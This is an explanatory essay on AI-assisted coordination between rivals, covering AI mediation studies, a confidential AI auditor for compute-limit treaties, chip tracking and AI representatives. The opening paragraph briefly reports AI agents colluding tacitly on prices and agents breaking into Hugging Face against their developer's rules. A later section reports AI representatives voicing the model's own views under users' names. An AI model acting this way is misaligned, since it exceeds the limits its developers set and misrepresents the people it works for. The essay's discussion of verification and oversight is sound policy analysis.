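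AI agents sometimes cooperate too readily. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that they tend towards tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also cooperated well, against their developer's rules. Governments that send AI delegates to negotiate need the delegates to cooperate on their governments' terms, which is harder to test than whether they cooperate at all.

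### Finding common ground

The best-known test of AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people. Each member of a small group wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. Members voted on these, criticised the one that won and received a revised version. Each question took about 15 minutes.

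Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups without any mediation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider the AI's speed, fairness and ability to handle large groups more important than its modest lead over human mediators in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

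The participants had no reason to lie about their opinions, and nobody had to give anything up afterwards. A search for agreement can also favour vague wording. Two rival governments would both endorse "countries should develop AI responsibly" without changing anything they do. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a more basic criticism by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind.

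A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders came closer to a real conflict. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate discussions, partly about what they would refuse to do and what they wouldn't accept from others. About 120 people then took part in a joint discussion.

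The organisers looked for statements with the highest *minimum* support across the three groups. On this measure, a statement with 70%, 68% and 65% support in the three groups beats one with 95%, 90% and 40%. A language model condensed the best statements, representatives of each side reviewed the wording, and everyone voted. Five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, each won at least 90% support in every group.

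Getting that result during a war is impressive, but the participants had all chosen to work for peace, and the project had no comparison group. The participants were also demanding action from other people, whereas negotiators for hostile states have to promise things that their own side would rather not do.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

Rivals that agree on terms may still expect each other to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that countries have violated it. Inspections could detect cheating, but inspectors who could check an AI laboratory thoroughly might also learn its most valuable secrets, so developers have good reason to keep them out. An AI inspector could read everything and report only whether the laboratory had kept the agreement.

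Suppose two countries agree not to use more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train any AI model. The steps below combine Forethought's proposal for a confidential AI auditor with measures from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements.

1. Each country declares its AI chips and moves them into data centres that inspectors can enter.
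2. The countries agree on the auditor's questions, such as "Did any training run here exceed the limit?"
3. Cameras, power meters and network sensors record what the chips are doing. The developer hands over its training logs, and inspectors rerun samples of the work to see whether they get the same results.
4. The AI auditor compares the logs with the measurements and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
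5. It sends both countries the same report, with its answers and how sure it is that it had all the data and that nobody tried to mislead it.
6. The auditor's operators delete the developer's data.

The inspecting country learns whether its rival kept to the limit and how far to trust that answer, but not how the rival's models work or what the permitted training was for. The inspected country learns exactly what the inspecting country has been told. If the auditor can't reach an answer, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

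Such inspections don't have to be perfect. When the risk of disaster is 3% in the race-or-pause game, a developer that secretly breaks a joint pause gets 7 instead of 4. But if its rival finds out in time and starts racing too, it gets only 2. With a probability $d$ of discovery, cheating is a mistake when

$$7(1-d)+2d<4,\quad\text{that is, } d>60\%.$$

Nobody could run the whole arrangement today. Forethought considers the auditor one of its hardest proposals because the really useful versions would need to be extremely reliable. Cryptographers can already prove some facts about a computation without revealing all of it, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that existing methods still expose the model's architecture, which developers guard closely. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the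 rules properly at home.

### How much could a cheat hide?

The auditor can examine only the chips that somebody declares or finds. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

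Chips that already exist are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for.

A hidden data centre needs power and cooling, which can reveal it. One program for analysing satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

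Whether that matters depends on the limit. The four proposals that set one would ban training runs above limits of $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ calculations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach these limits if each chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed.

| Hidden chips | $10^{24}$ limit | $10^{25}$ limit | $10^{27}$ limit |
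|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

On these figures, governments could probably enforce the loosest limit for now. A violator would need about 100,000 chips to exceed it within a year, and a site that size is hard to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that someone could. The strictest limit looks unenforceable, because a data center that satellites can't distinguish from a hotel could exceed it in a month.

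A loose limit won't stay useful, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. The limit has to fall over time to cover the same dangers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that progress in distributed training may let developers combine many small sites into one large training run. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if governments made it soon.

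### A representative for everyone

Governments and large companies will have good AI advisers before most citizens do. Giving every person an AI representative would reduce that inequality and could let millions of people take part in decisions they have no time to follow.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that tries this. An agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements and can add one. The user can correct anything the agent wrote, and a weekly email points out the contribution most likely to be wrong. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

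The agents that acted alone wrote opinions that sounded alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745 when agents worked from memory and 0.649 when they had interviewed their users about the topic. The gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from agents that had done interviews. Agents with more information about their users did not give more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents running on outside systems were just as similar. A likely explanation is that the agents were partly giving the language model's opinion under the user's name.

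If millions of representatives did that, a vote among them would mostly measure the views a few AI companies had trained into their models. Interviewing people on each topic seems to help, but it uses up the time the representatives were supposed to save them.

Equal access may not produce equal results either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people delegated negotiations to AI agents, and the results still varied substantially depending on whom the agent represented. Some people also won't want an AI to represent them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join discussions that AI helped to run, though the survey didn't show them what the AI could do.

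### Would rivals accept the same adviser?

Choosing a shared AI adviser is a coordination problem too. Most of the leading models come from American or Chinese companies, and either government could suspect that the other country's model gives biased forecasts or leaks users' questions. A government could guard against leaks by running the model on its own computers, but the weights could still contain a hidden bias.

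Arbitrators have a partial solution. Each side picks one member of a panel, those two pick a third, and the majority decides. With forecasts, the sides could use the middle figure. If the American system estimates 10%, the Chinese system 3% and the jointly chosen one 8%, the result is 8%, and lowering the Chinese estimate to zero wouldn't change it. The panel works less well if all three systems share weaknesses. A commenter on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* expects negotiation tools built on the same model to have this problem.

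The peacebuilding project suggests that people can also use an AI system without trusting it much. The language model only drafted statements, and the final vote involved no AI. Governments could use AI to draft a treaty in the same way, since their lawyers can read the draft. They can't check a forecast or a confidential inspection by reading it, so those uses need far more trust.

Governments can at least take the first step with little risk. They give up nothing by testing a shared forecaster on next year's oil price, and they can ignore the answer. A government that pauses AI development, by contrast, may lose a great deal if its rival doesn't.

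### Threats, cliques and lock-in

Tools that make promises believable also make threats believable. A country could program an AI system to attack a rival's power grid unless the rival gave up territory, and leave its officials no way to call off the attack. If two countries did this to each other, neither could back down. Forethought warned in 2025 of a race to extort opponents this way.

An agreement that nobody can cancel may also lock in a mistake. If governments had an AI system permanently enforce a limit on computing set in 2027, they might be stuck with it after learning that the danger came from something else. An expiry date would prevent that, but it would also weaken some of the most useful promises. For example, a promise by the winner of a race to superintelligence to share its gains has to last as long as the winner remains in control.

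Small groups may benefit most from AI coordination tools. Ten plotters can already agree on a plan more easily than ten million citizens can agree to stop them, and a confidential AI mediator would make it even easier for the plotters. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coups among the dangers, but argues that better coordination may be close to necessary for safely getting through the arrival of powerful AI, and that somebody will build these tools anyway. The second argument is a good reason to work on safer versions, but a weak reason to speed up the whole technology.

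Much of the danger comes from secret agreements. An arms inspector has to keep a laboratory's data confidential, but the treaty can be public. Companies that offer AI mediation could similarly publish who has made a deal and what it covers. This would cause problems for a cartel but not for an agreement to pause AI development.

### Is there time to ask people?

Krueger's argument that waiting for human decisions is suicidal applies to coordination too. If AI delegates can reach a deal in seconds, a government that consults its parliament for a month may be left out.

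Parliaments could decide in advance what their AI delegates may accept. For example, a parliament could authorise any joint pause of up to six months that includes inspections, and require the delegate to seek approval for anything else. Human ambassadors already work this way. However, parliaments can't write instructions for situations nobody has imagined, and a delegate that seeks approval too often is as slow as a person. But an early agreement to slow down would give people more time to decide what should happen next.

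### Who gains by going first?

A country can benefit from a negotiation assistant even if no other country has one, especially if its delegation is too small to read 100,000 pages. Forethought expects these tools to spread more slowly in diplomacy than in business and worries that wealthy users will get the most from them, so partial adoption could leave poor countries further behind.

A developer takes a bigger risk if it accepts inspections and its rival does not. Suppose inspectors confirm that the developer has paused. If both developers put the danger of racing at 10%, the rival will want to pause too, now that it knows the pause is real. If both put the danger at 3%, the rival learns only that it can win by racing. A developer should therefore find out how its rival sees the danger before inviting inspectors, or offer inspections on condition that the rival accepts them too.

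Chip tracking needs the fewest participants. If the governments with authority over TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers required it, they could track nearly all new advanced AI chips even if some of the countries that buy them didn't agree. Countries that stayed out could still train models on the chips they already had.
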